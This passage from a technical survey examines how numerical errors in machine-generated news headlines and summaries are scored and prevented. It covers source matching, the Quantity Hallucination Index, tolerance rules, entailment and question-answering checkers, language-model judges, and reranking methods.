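For whole headlines, the measure can show whether a change to a system brings it closer to the journalists' choices, if the training data and test articles stay the same. For example, Qian and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with and without their written reasoning. It matched 77.20% of the NumHG references with the reasoning and 70.33% without it. With 3,579 test articles, that gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show whether the number of false figures also fell. In their XSum tests, removing the topic and the entities from the reasoning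 lowered the score by 6.0 points, while removing the numbers and the calculation lowered it by only 2.1. Much of the benefit on that dataset therefore came from choosing the journalist's topic.

Reporting the four shares in the table for BRIO's copy items would be more useful than reporting a single percentage. Headlines without a number could then count as omissions, and human checkers could concentrate on the 18.5% with a single different numeral. They would also need to read a sample of the matches, since BART's "top suspects" headline would otherwise be counted as correct. For both checks, they would have to compare the headlines with the article.

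## Scoring a number by looking for it in the source

A program can do part of that comparison by searching the article for each number in the summary. This method, source matching, needs no reference summary and accepts any number in the article, even if the journalist chose a different one. A true headline about the 16 dead in Ciudad Madero passes, although numeral accuracy would count it as a failure.

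### From text to matched quantities

Suppose an article mentions "2.5K jobs" and its summary has "two thousand five hundred jobs". Source matching then takes five steps:

1. Extract every number from both texts. Search patterns find regular forms such as a currency sign followed by digits, and a named-entity recognizer, a model that labels names, dates and amounts, finds many of the others.
2. Normalize the numbers, so that "2.5K", "2,500" and "two thousand five hundred" all become 2500.
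3. Attach the unit and the object, here jobs.
4. Look in the source for a quantity with the same value and, in stricter versions, the same unit and object.
5. Divide the number of matched quantities by the number of quantities in the summary. The result is the summary's precision.

Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues (2023) present *CQE*, an open-source tool for the first three steps. It uses the sentence's grammar and a dictionary of units to find a value, its unit, the concept it belongs to, and whether the quantity is rising or falling. They knew of no earlier system that detected the concept. Simple scoring schemes still skip that step.

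Errors can arise before any matching begins. Li and Liu compared their detector of invented amounts with labels that two annotators agreed on. The detector missed one of 88 summaries with invented amounts that had a currency sign, but 34 of 73 with invented amounts that lacked one, such as "3.3 billion". Li and Liu blame the difficulty of checking amounts against the source, but 32 of the 34 misses involved source texts with no amounts. Any amount in those summaries was unsupported, so the fault must lie in what the program extracted or counted. They also acknowledge that an invented value can escape detection by matching an unrelated number in the source.

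### Two precision formulas

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, define a precision for names:

precision against the source = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

N(h) is the number of named entities in the generated summary, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those that also occur in the source. Replacing the source with the reference summary gives a second score, which is more like numeral accuracy.

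The formula would work equally well for numbers, but Nan and colleagues left out numerals, dates and times because their forms vary too much to match reliably. Their matching rule would also be too loose for them. It accepts a name in the summary if any part of it, apart from words like "the", occurs in the source, so "Barack Obama" matches "Obama". Under the same rule, "May 2017" would match any mention of May, and "$3.3 billion" would match any amount in billions.

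The precision for a set of summaries also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one summary has a single number, which doesn't match the source, and another has nine numbers, which all do. The average of the two precisions is 0.5, but pooling the ten numbers gives 0.9. Nan and colleagues report both kinds of average. Precision is undefined for a summary without numbers, because the formula would divide by zero.

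Mukherjee, Bohra and colleagues (2022), in *ECTSum*, apply the idea to numbers in summaries of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. Their dataset pairs 2,425 transcripts, averaging about 2,900 words, with bullet points of about 50 words from Reuters. They define

number precision = numbers in the summary that appear in the source / all numbers in the summary

but don't specify how to match different forms of a number.

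| System | ROUGE-1 | Number precision |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.327 | 0.594 |
| LED | 0.450 | 0.679 |
| Pegasus | 0.334 | 0.783 |
| T5 | 0.363 | 0.796 |
| LongT5 | 0.438 | 0.812 |
| BigBird | 0.344 | 0.844 |
| ECT-BPS | 0.467 | 0.916 |
| Six extractive systems | 0.122–0.314 | 1.00 |

LED, a model for long documents, has the second-highest ROUGE-1, yet almost a third of its numbers don't appear in the transcripts. BART, which matched the most reference numerals on NumHG, comes last here, although the texts and training differ between the two comparisons. The extractive systems score 1.00 automatically because they copy whole sentences.

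ECT-BPS, the system Mukherjee and colleagues built, also has an advantage by design because it copies numbers from selected sentences of the transcript into the summary. Numbers copied this way should always match. The 8% that don't may partly reflect differences in form, such as "q2" for "second quarter", but Mukherjee and colleagues don't explain them.

A limited human evaluation agrees with the scores. Ten analysts at Goldman Sachs compared ECT-BPS with LED on 75 calls and found ECT-BPS more factually correct on 45, LED on 18, and the two equal on 12. The comparison covered only two systems and all kinds of facts, not just numbers, so it can't show that number precision would correctly rank systems closer in quality.

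The score would miss errors in the summaries of a call by FleetCor Technologies. LED's summary forecasts adjusted earnings of $12.80 to $13.90 per share for the third quarter. The analysts marked this as wrong and accepted ECT-BPS's forecast of $3.35 to $3.55. The $12.80 seems to be the lower end of the full-year forecast, so source matching would accept it. Mukherjee and colleagues also fault ECT-BPS for leaving out "adjusted" in its full-year forecast. Adjusted earnings per share are a different measure from earnings per share, but both numbers in that forecast would pass.

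Later work still uses this measure. *Instruction-Guided Bullet Point Summarization of Long Financial Earnings Call Transcripts* (2024) reports a 2.51% gain in number precision for a newer system. This gain shows that more of the system's numbers appear somewhere in the transcripts, but not that the system attached them to the right quarter or financial measure.

### What passes in the Mexican article

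In its simplest form, source matching passes "Mexico Gunmen Kill 55" and fails "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35" because the article contains 55 but not 35. An obvious remedy is to accept any sum or difference of two numbers in the article.

| Number after "Mexico Gunmen Kill" | Exact match | With sums and differences | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | fails | passes (19 + 16) | yes |
| 55 | passes | passes | no |
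| 34 | fails | passes (30 gunmen + 4 wounded) | no |
| 23 | fails | passes (19 dead + 4 wounded) | no |
| 42 | fails | fails | no |

The opening of the article contains eight different values: 2, 4, 6, 16, 19, 30, 55 and 60. They form 28 pairs, each with a sum and a difference. After removing duplicates and values already in the article, 46 new values remain, and only one of them, 35, is right for this headline. 43 of the whole numbers from 1 to 60 would now pass. If the program also allowed an error of 5%, every whole number in that range would pass except 1, 7 and 9.

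A typical NumHG article has about 14 numbers. If all 14 are different, they form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs and up to 182 sums and differences, before any multiplication or division. Fewer than 4% of NumHG's headline numbers come from addition or subtraction, so accepting sums and differences would let few additional correct numbers pass, but would add many values that an invented number could match by chance.

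Labeling each number with the object it counts helps. If the program combines only counts of the dead (16, 19, 55 and 60), it gets six pairs and 12 new values instead of 46, but 11 of the 12 are still wrong. One of the wrong values is 3, the difference between the tolls of the two attacks. The other ten use the count of bodies in the mine or of people killed at clinics over nearly two years. To exclude those, the program would also need to know which event and period each number refers to.

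The Associated Press's full story, *Gunmen kill 19 people at drug rehab clinic in northern Mexico*, is harder still. Its opening is nearly identical to the NumHG text, but it adds that the authorities first put the toll in Ciudad Madero at 20, then reduced it to 16. A headline with 20 dead in Ciudad Madero would match the value, the object and the place, although the story reports that the figure was wrong. The story also mentions 18 gunmen who died during attacks on soldiers in April. The headline "Gunmen Kill 18" would match the number and both main words next to it, but it would wrongly report that gunmen killed 18 people.

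Zhao and colleagues trained their quantity checker on errors of these kinds. They created false summaries by replacing a quantity with another of the same type from the same article, such as one date with another. Source matching without units and objects would pass all of these summaries, but it would catch the 11 deaths in the summary about the Indonesian volcano, because the article has only "more than a dozen".

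### The Quantity Hallucination Index

Katwe and colleagues use a more elaborate method in their Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI), one of three parts of a composite score. It compares the quantities in the source (I), the reference (R) and the generated summary (G). Two quantities match if they pass any of four tests:

- Exact: they have the same value after normalization, like "2,500" and "2.5K".
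- Epsilon: their values are within 5% of each other, like 2.5 million and 2,487,000.
- Derived: arithmetic on the source's numbers gives the value, as when quarterly figures of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion give $2.5 billion for the half-year.
- Temporal: they refer to the same date, once the program has worked out expressions such as "last Tuesday" from the publication date.

The program also links each number to a nearby noun phrase or name. It uses the link only to choose among several matching numbers, so the 55 in "Mexico Gunmen Kill 55" still matches the 55 bodies.

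From the matches, the program computes five factors. Writing n for the number of quantities in a set, they are:

- extractiveness, EF = 3n(I∩R∩G) / (n(I) + n(R) + n(G))
- positive hallucination, PH = 2n(R∩G) / (n(R) + n(G))
- over-focus, OF = 2n(I∩G) / (n(I) + n(G))
- negative hallucination, NH = the share of G that is in neither I nor R
- lost focus, LF = (n(R) − n(I∩R) + n(I∩R∩G)) / (n(R) + n(G))

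EF and PH count in the summary's favour and the other three against it:

QHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

In the simplest perfect case, the source, the reference and the summary each contain one number, and it is the same in all three. EF, PH and OF are then 1, NH is 0, and LF is (1 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The score is 2e / (3e + 1 + e^0.5) = 5.44/10.80, or about 0.50. The table compares this score with those for two kinds of unsupported number, again with one number in each text.

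| Case | EF | PH | OF | NH | LF | QHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three texts have the same number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.503 |
| Summary and reference share a number that the source lacks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Source and reference share a number, but the summary invents another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.298 |

A number with no support in the source therefore scores slightly higher than a fully supported one if the reference also contains it. Katwe and colleagues treat such numbers as beneficial abstraction. This scoring may suit paraphrases, but it also rewards a model for reproducing the figure of 10 injured from the headline about the Orlando day care centre, where the article gives "about a dozen".

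The perfect summary scores only 0.50 because two of the penalties apply to it. Katwe and colleagues describe over-focus (OF) as source content in the summary that is missing from the reference, but their formula counts everything the summary shares with the source. They describe lost focus (LF) as reference content missing from the summary, yet LF is 0.5 when the summary includes the reference's number and 0 when it has an invented number instead. If OF and LF matched these descriptions, both would be 0 for a perfect summary, and its score would be 2e / (2e + 3) = 0.64.

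That is also the highest value the formula can give, because EF and PH cannot exceed 1 and the three penalties cannot fall below 0. With the factors as published, a summary whose numbers all match both the reference and the source scores between 0.50 and 0.51. Katwe and colleagues nevertheless report a QHI of 0.95 in a case study about aspirin, where the summary's only number is correct. The published formula can't have produced that figure. Their index for names has the same form, and its values in a table of medical examples range from 0.27 to 0.47, which the formula allows. The case studies may therefore come from another version of the formula, or may only be illustrations.

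The index also depends on a reference, although Katwe and colleagues describe the reference as optional. Without one, EF, PH and LF are all 0. A summary that copies the only number in its source then has an OF of 1 and scores 0.298, the same as a summary that invents a number.

For the Mexican article, with its eight values and a reference of 35, the correct headline scores 0.51, and so do the versions with 34 and 36. Both numbers are within 5% of the reference, and both match the source as sums (30 + 4 and 30 + 6), assuming that the derived test covers any two numbers. "Mexico Gunmen Kill 55" scores 0.38 and "Mexico Gunmen Kill 42" scores 0.30. The index therefore distinguishes a number taken from elsewhere in the article from an invented one, but not the correct total from a number close to it.

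Katwe and colleagues tested QHI on SummEval, a set of 1,600 human-rated summaries written by 16 systems for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. QHI's rank correlation with the human ratings is 0.39 for system averages and 0.08 for individual summaries. With 16 systems, a correlation of 0.39 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about 13% of the time. A correlation of 0.08 is too weak for a user to decide which summary to distrust from its QHI score.

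The 0.39 may not come from ratings of quantities. One table presents it as agreement with such ratings, but the same figure appears elsewhere in the paper as the correlation with the average of SummEval's four general ratings. QHI correlates at 0.47 with relevance but only 0.07 with consistency, the rating closest to faithfulness. However, 81.6% of the summaries received the top rating for consistency, which leaves little variation for any score to predict.

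### How much difference to allow

A tolerance of 5% is common in other tests of numerical answers. *ChartAgent* (2025), which presents a system for answering questions about charts, lists nine earlier works in that field that use it. The tolerance makes sense for charts because a reader can only estimate a value from the height of a bar. A summarizer usually has the exact figure in the text, so accepting a 4% error needs another justification, such as rounding.

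The effect of the tolerance depends on the kind of number:

| Number in the source | Values accepted at 5% | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The year 2026 | 1925 to 2127 | An event moves by a century |
| 102 points in a 102–98 win | 97 to 107 | The winner gets the loser's score |
| 35 deaths | 34 to 36 | A wrong sum passes |
| Sales of $97.28 billion | $92.42 billion to $102.14 billion | Sales are off by nearly $5 billion |

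With a 5% tolerance, counts below 20 must match exactly. From 20 upwards, the tolerance allows an error of at least one, and for the nearly 23,000 people killed in Mexico's drug war by the time of the shootings, it would allow an error of about 1,150. QHI's temporal test could compare years properly, but a number only has to pass one test to count as a match, so a wrong year could still pass the 5% test if the program also treats it as an ordinary number.

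Other benchmarks adjust the rule to the quantity. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the 5% margin for most numbers but requires an exact match for years. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, sets a separate range for each numerical question. It allows no error for the 44% of numerical answers that are counts up to 50 or inherently exact quantities. Such ranges are more reliable than a single percentage, but someone has to write them in advance, which is difficult when a summary could use any number in the article.

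*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which 99% of the answers are numerical, uses the relative error between an answer ŷ and the correct value y:

relative error = |ŷ − y| / |y| × 100%

Its default tolerance is zero. If the correct value is 543 million, an answer of 543.1 million fails by default but passes at a tolerance of 0.1%, since the error is about 0.02%. Zero tolerance suits questions with one exact answer, but it would reject a headline that rounds the car's $34.65 million sale price to $34.7 million.

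A percentage margin can also be too strict. Rounding 7.4 to 7 changes it by 5.4%, which falls outside the usual margin. "Drops over 1%" is true of an index that fell 1.67%, although the two numbers differ by 40%. To accept it, a program would have to treat "over 1%" as a lower limit instead of comparing the numbers directly.

For summaries, a better rule might be to round the source's number to the precision the summary uses and require an exact match. This would accept 34.7 for 34.65 and 7 for 7.4, but reject a wrong year, a swapped basketball score and a toll of 34. Zeros at the end of a number are still ambiguous. The "40 dead" in a headline could be 35 rounded to the nearest ten, but most readers would take it as an exact count. A cautious program would therefore accept 40 only after a word such as "about" or "nearly".

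## Entailment models, question answering and language-model judges as number checkers

A rounding rule can determine whether two values agree, but not what they refer to, such as that 55 is the number of bodies in a mine. To identify that, a checker has to relate each number to the words around it in the source and the summary. Researchers have trained or prompted several kinds of model to do this. Most of them check all kinds of facts, so there is less evidence on numbers alone than on errors in general.

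### How the checkers treat a number

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) introduced FactCC, an early entailment checker for summaries. FactCC was trained on automatically generated examples, with paraphrased sentences as supported claims and negated sentences or sentences with a swapped name, pronoun or number as unsupported ones. HERMAN, the quantity checker of Zhao and colleagues, also learned from swaps. Swaps teach a model to treat a changed number as an error. But neither paraphrasing nor swapping produces a correct total, so FactCC's training data has no examples of a number that is correct because it is the sum of two others.

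SummaC applies existing entailment models to pairs of source and summary sentences and combines the scores. AlignScore compares each summary sentence with longer chunks of the source. MiniCheck is a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim, and one version with seven billion parameters can process 32,000 tokens at once.

Question-answering metrics such as QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source, and compare the answers. For "Mexico Gunmen Kill 55", the question might be "How many people did the gunmen kill?" The source might yield 19, which doesn't match 55, so the metric would catch an error that source matching misses. However, the correct headline with 35 would probably fail too, because a system that picks its answer from the text can find 19 or 16 but not their sum. Comparing the answers can also go wrong, since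 counting shared words would treat "35" and "thirty-five" as different, while a similarity score like BERTScore might treat 35 and 19 as nearly the same.

A language-model judge reads the source and the summary together and gives a verdict or a rating. If the source gives separate tolls for two attacks, the judge can find both, work out that they come from different attacks, and add them, but whether it does so depends on the model and the prompt.

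### "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35", one sentence at a time

Suppose an entailment checker has to decide whether the claim "gunmen in Mexico killed 35 people" follows from the article. One sentence reports the 19 men killed at the rehabilitation centre, and another reports the 16 people killed in the second attack. The claim follows only from the two sentences together.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, write out a common way to apply such checkers to long documents. For each summary sentence s, a program retrieves the K most similar source sentences and extends each by w neighbouring sentences on either side. The checker M then scores s against each of the resulting snippets dₖ, and the best score counts:

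score(s) = maxₖ M(s, dₖ)

With w = 0, every snippet is a single sentence. If the sentence with 19 gives the claim a score of 0.05 and the sentence with 16 gives it 0.04 (invented figures), the correct headline scores 0.05. "Mexico Gunmen Kill 19" might score 0.9, because one sentence supports it directly. The checker therefore gives a higher score to a headline that leaves out the other 16 deaths. Combining the two low scores differently would not help, since each shows only that one sentence is insufficient.

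A summary's score is the average of its sentence scores, so one wrong number in a ten-sentence summary can lower the score by at most 0.1, even if the checker detects the error with complete confidence.

A wider snippet can include both tolls if their sentences are close together. Mujahid and colleagues widened w from 0 to 2 on summaries of European human rights judgments. The average AlignScore rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's average from 0.47 to 0.60, while one version of SummaC rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. They treat the higher scores as an improvement, but they had no human labels for these summaries. Wider snippets also contain more text that might seem to support a claim, so the scores of false claims could rise too.

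A checker given both sentences still has to add the numbers. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this ability with 2,634 claims based on school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a short document with two claims, one giving the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. MiniCheck's seven-billion-parameter version judged 51.3% of the claims correctly, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

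Rao and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before deciding. It reached only 52.2%, but a version trained on extra scientific and arithmetic examples reached 61.0%. Some of these examples came from the same collection of mathematics claims, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format. Many of the problems are harder than 19 + 16. Still, a user has little reason to think a small checker did the addition when it accepts a correct sum in a summary.

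### Tests on errors of all kinds

A good test of a checker changes one fact and leaves everything else alone. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people make such changes to CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, producing 889 pairs of original and altered summaries. The table shows how five checkers did on the 693 pairs for which the instructions specified the type of error.

| Checker | Edited summary scored lower (%) | AUC, all errors (%) | AUC, intrinsic entity errors (%) |
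|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| QuestEval | 78.6 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 | 58.0 |
| Q², a question-answering metric | 65.7 | 64.2 | 71.7 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.2 | 62.9 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. AUC matters more in practice than the first column because a user normally has one summary to judge and no corrected version to compare it with. SummaC detected about two thirds of the edits when given both versions, but its scores barely separated faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

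*BUMP* has no separate category for numbers. In one pair, the article says the drugs from one seizure were worth more than $105 million and mentions nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine from another. The edited summary puts the value at more than $250 million. Ma and colleagues classify this as an intrinsic entity error, together with wrong names and objects, while they count wrong dates as circumstance errors. The last column therefore includes some wrong numbers, but they are mixed with other errors. FactCC's weak result there is still discouraging, because its developers trained it to detect swapped names and numbers.

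The survey by Tang and colleagues also doesn't report number errors separately. It measures recall, the share of unfaithful summaries that a checker flags, for several types of error. Wrong numbers would mostly fall under noun-phrase errors, along with wrong names and places. For XSum summaries that misuse a noun phrase from the source, recall was 33% for QuestEval, 54% for the trained version of SummaC and 67% for QAFactEval. In 2023, ChatGPT's recall on these summaries ranged from 56% to 83% across four published prompts.

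A judge can easily achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything. When prompted to reason step by step, ChatGPT had 83% recall on those errors, but its balanced accuracy on XSum summaries from the oldest models was 50.1%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unfaithful summaries a judge rejects and the share of faithful ones it accepts, so a judge that rejects 80% of the unfaithful summaries and scores 50% must also reject 80% of the faithful ones.

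Ramprasad and Wallace asked whether checkers respond to facts or to wording. They took summaries that human annotators had marked as inconsistent and minimally corrected, and measured how much each correction raised the score. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the summaries without changing the facts, which should not change the scores.

QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. SummaC's and AlignScore's scores changed sharply after harmless edits, and MiniCheck's often fell when a sentence was reworded with a negation that kept its meaning. Most of the checkers also scored a flawed summary higher after the researchers added an unrelated sentence from the source, even though the error remained. The exception was a judge based on GPT-4o-mini, which consistently rated the corrected versions higher and whose scores changed little after harmless edits.

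Empty phrases can also raise a score. AlignScore gave 0.33 to the sentence "The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013". When Ramprasad and Wallace appended a statement that the summary entails the information in the document, the score rose to 0.76. They chose this example for its effect, but across the whole test such additions raised the scores of most trained checkers by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. A fixed pass mark is therefore risky, because such phrases could lift a summary with a wrong date above it.

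The same kinds of harmless edit also cause problems for checkers when the source documents are long. Mujahid and colleagues applied seven of them to summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. MiniCheck was among the more stable checkers, though it had difficulty with negation, while AlignScore's scores fell sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased or shortened. Because the study inserted no errors, it measures false alarms but not missed errors, so a checker that gave every summary the same score would have passed perfectly.

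### Tests that change only the number

Some newer benchmarks treat numbers separately. *SummExecEdit* (2024), for example, has one label for changed numbers, percentages and sums of money in summaries and another for changed dates. The most detailed results come from fact-checking. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in real claims and asked language models to judge each claim against a set of evidence.

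They started with 260 true claims. Some changes kept the claim true, such as rounding 1,025 dollars to "about 1000 dollars". Others made it false by replacing the number with a random one with the same number of digits, or by raising it by about 10% and writing it in words. The table gives results for models that received instructions but no examples.

| Model | Original true claims accepted (%) | Rounded true claims accepted (%) | Random numbers rejected (%) | Numbers a tenth too high rejected (%) |
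|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 75.3 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7 | 60.7 | 96.7 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 68.8 | 90.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 87.3 | 71.8 | 91.1 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 56.8 |

All the models except GPT-5 caught the small increases clearly less often than random numbers. Reporting a death toll of 35 as 38 or 39 would be an error of this size. GPT-4o missed more than a quarter of the increases, and GPT-4o-mini missed 43%. The notation is probably not the main reason, because GPT-4o accepted true claims about equally often whether the number was in digits or in words.

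GPT-5 had the best result on small increases, but it also rejected almost a quarter of the original true claims. A model that rejects claims readily will catch more altered numbers even if it is no better at comparing numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on the original claims and the random numbers, but it rejected 39% of the true claims when their numbers were rounded. If used to check headlines, it might reject "$34.7 million" for a car that sold for $34.65 million.

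Aarnes and Setty emphasize that even leading commercial models lost up to 62 percentage points of accuracy, a drop that comes from claims in which the researchers had replaced the digits with # signs. The models tended to fill in the hidden number from the evidence and accept the claim. This is poor fact-checking, but it has little bearing on summaries because the numbers were hidden rather than wrong.

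The prompt can affect whether a model treats a numerical difference as rounding or as an error. In one case, the claim gave $330,000 and the evidence $300,000. A model treated the difference as minor when the prompt had no examples, but as a significant mismatch when it included examples of altered claims. With such examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode rejected 86.9% of the small increases, up from 82.6%, but accepted only 63.1% of the original true claims, down from 71.5%. The examples seem to have made the model stricter in general, and only slightly better at telling right numbers from wrong ones.

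Error rates could well be lower for judging summaries than for fact-checking, because every number in a summary should be traceable to one document. In fact-checking, the evidence can be long and incomplete, which may explain some of the rejected true claims, and a model may have learned in training whether a well-known claim is true.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, used summaries instead. GPT-4o inserted single errors into CNN/DailyMail summaries, and two small models built for rating text scored each summary from 1 to 5. One of them, Themis, typically gave 2 for a swapped name and 3 for a swapped number or date. It also gave 3 for a spelling mistake, so a user can't tell from a 3 whether the summary has a typo or the wrong death toll.

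Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating, to trace how the models arrive at it, so their results don't show how often the models miss a wrong number entirely. The effect of a swapped number was concentrated at the number itself in the models' middle layers, which is consistent with the models comparing it with the article. This suggests that the models pick up the right kind of evidence but give it too little weight.

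### The case for language-model judges

Large judges are attractive mainly because they can do the arithmetic that MiniCheck apparently can't. GPT-4o-mini, a small model by today's standards, was also the steadiest checker in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests.

General accuracy is a weaker argument, at least for the models with published results. Rao and colleagues report scores on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,300 human-labelled test claims, many of them written by language models. MiniCheck, a specialist model with seven billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 75.9% for GPT-4o and 70.4% for AlignScore. On ordinary claims, it therefore did as well as the large general models of 2024. None of the tests described here covers the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger, and none measures how well a large judge checks sums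 in summaries.

The simplest objection to language-model judges is cost. Katwe and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-4 judge at $0.15 per document, or $15,000 for 100,000 summaries, while their own Quantity Hallucination Index runs on an ordinary processor. Prices vary greatly between models, so the figure is only a rough guide. For a newsroom that checks a few hundred summaries a day, a judge costs little compared with paying an editor to check them. The cost matters more to researchers who want to score every output during training.

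A more serious concern is that a judge may rely on facts it learned in training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia articles and with versions altered to contain false facts. With the original articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the altered articles, this rose to 3.1%, because the unsupported summary now matched the real world. The failure is rare, but news stories are prone to it because early death tolls often change. A judge that has learned the final toll might reject a summary that faithfully repeats the number in the article.

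Judges can also accept a number too easily. In an experiment from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model received a problem that gave no prices but asked for a total in dollars. The model correctly replied that it could not determine the total when the question mentioned an irrelevant fact, the seller's birthplace, but when the question instead mentioned an invented price of $3, it multiplied that price by 14 and answered $42. On other questions, models sometimes attributed the invented figure to the passage itself. These models were answering questions, not judging summaries, but a judge could make a similar mistake if a summary mentions an unsupported figure in passing and the judge is mainly checking the main claim.

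Judges can be inconsistent too. The four ChatGPT prompts in the survey by Tang and colleagues differed by up to 28 percentage points in recall on the same set of errors. Splitting a summary into small claims does not always help. Jeong and colleagues tested FActScore, which uses a language model to check each claim separately, on summaries of short stories and books. Its rank correlation with human factuality ratings was only 0.19 for the short stories and 0.16 for the books.

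A judge's verdict on a number is easier to trust if the judge also shows how the number was derived. A prompt could instruct the judge to list each number's operands, the sentences they come from and the operation that links them, much as NumHG's annotators wrote Add(19,16). A program could then confirm that both operands occur in those sentences and check the addition. The judge would still have to decide whether the two attacks had different victims, but an editor could check that decision by reading two sentences instead of the whole article.

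## Methods that reduce numerical errors and what they show about the causes

Checkers flag wrong numbers for someone to correct. Other methods try to prevent them by changing the training references, how a summary is chosen from several candidates, how the model works out a number, or what the reader finally sees. If one of these changes makes errors rarer, that suggests a cause at that point, but the method may instead be compensating for a fault elsewhere. For example, discarding summaries with wrong numbers would help whether the encoder or the decoder caused the errors.

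### Choosing another candidate

Beam search produces several candidate summaries and outputs the most probable one. If a less probable candidate has the right number, the model was able to generate it, and the error came from the ranking. HERMAN, the quantity checker of Zhao and colleagues, reranks the candidates by how well the article supports their quantities.

HERMAN learned from pairs of XSum summaries. Each pair had the journalist's reference, which counted as verified, and a copy with swapped quantities, which counted as unverified. Given an article and a candidate summary, HERMAN labels each quantity as verified or unverified and scores the whole summary. The system outputs the candidate with the highest score.

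On new pairs of this kind, HERMAN was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that simply rejected every number found in the article might do better. It would reject all the altered summaries, because the replacement quantities always come from the article. It would also accept about 71% of the references, because roughly that share of the XSum references with a quantity have quantity tokens that the article lacks. Its accuracy would be about 85%. Zhao and colleagues don't report testing whether HERMAN learned something like this rule. The training labels also marked unsupported numbers as correct whenever a journalist had used them.

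The printed examples show mixed results. For an article about 1,440 cuts in savings rates, HERMAN improved the ranking by moving a summary with "more than 1,000" above one with "more than 1,500". In another example, it ranked a summary that gave a dead girl's age as six above one that correctly gave it as three.

The next table compares ways of choosing among BART's candidates on XSum.

| Candidate chosen | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | Quantities per summary |
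|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable (BART's own choice) | 41.54 | 49.64 | 44.57 | 0.89 |
| Highest HERMAN score | 43.52 | 47.88 | 44.79 | 0.92 |
| Most quantities in common with the article | 41.66 | 49.46 | 44.55 | 0.95 |
| Shortest | 46.95 | 45.50 | 45.40 | 0.69 |

HERMAN raised the ROUGE F1 score by 0.22 points, but choosing the shortest candidate summary raised it by 0.83. With the two older summarizers in the study, HERMAN beat the shortest candidate on F1, though its gains over the summarizers' own choices were no larger than 0.22 points. A wrong number barely changes a ROUGE score, so we can't tell from these results whether HERMAN reduced numerical errors.

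The human test is more relevant but very small. Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries. All three agreed on 19 pairs, and they favoured HERMAN's choice in 12 of those. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. The majority votes on the other 18 pairs split evenly, nine to nine. The volunteers read the reference summary along with the article, so they could count a number as supported even if it appeared only in the reference. The HERMAN results therefore do not establish whether better ranking would correct many wrong numbers.

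Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, offer stronger evidence on errors of all kinds. They kept BART's trained weights and changed only the decoding. One version reranks the candidates by a weighted combination of four automatic faithfulness scores. The other, called lookahead, acts while BART is still writing. For each possible next token, it completes the summary and scores the result h against the article, then chooses by

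log P(summary so far | article) + w · h(completed summary, article)

where w sets the weight of the faithfulness score. Human judges found no factual error in 43.5% of 200 XSum summaries from ordinary beam search, 49.5% with reranking and 56.5% with lookahead. The six-point gain from reranking could easily be chance, but the 13-point gain from lookahead probably isn't. Random sampling, which sometimes picks less probable tokens, managed only 32%.

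Since the encoder and decoder weights were the same throughout, part of BART's error rate must depend on how the system searches for a summary. The encoder may still contribute to the errors, because the faithfulness score is computed from the article separately and can compensate for weak encoder vectors. The result also may not extend to numbers. Lookahead used BERTScore between the summary and the article, and BERTScore is nearly perfect for a sentence with 20% in place of 2%. After "Mexico Gunmen Kill", it might even be higher for 19 or 55 than for 35, the only one of the three that the article doesn't contain.

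### Training against the article's other numbers

Because the usual training objective treats all wrong tokens alike, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to FRSUM, their training method, that singles out the tempting ones. For a correct number or name s and an alternative a from the same article, the penalty is

max(0, log p(a) − log p(s) + γ)

where γ is the margin by which the correct item should win. During training, they also disturb the encoder's output vectors in the direction that makes the correct item least probable, so that the model learns to cope with imperfect vectors.

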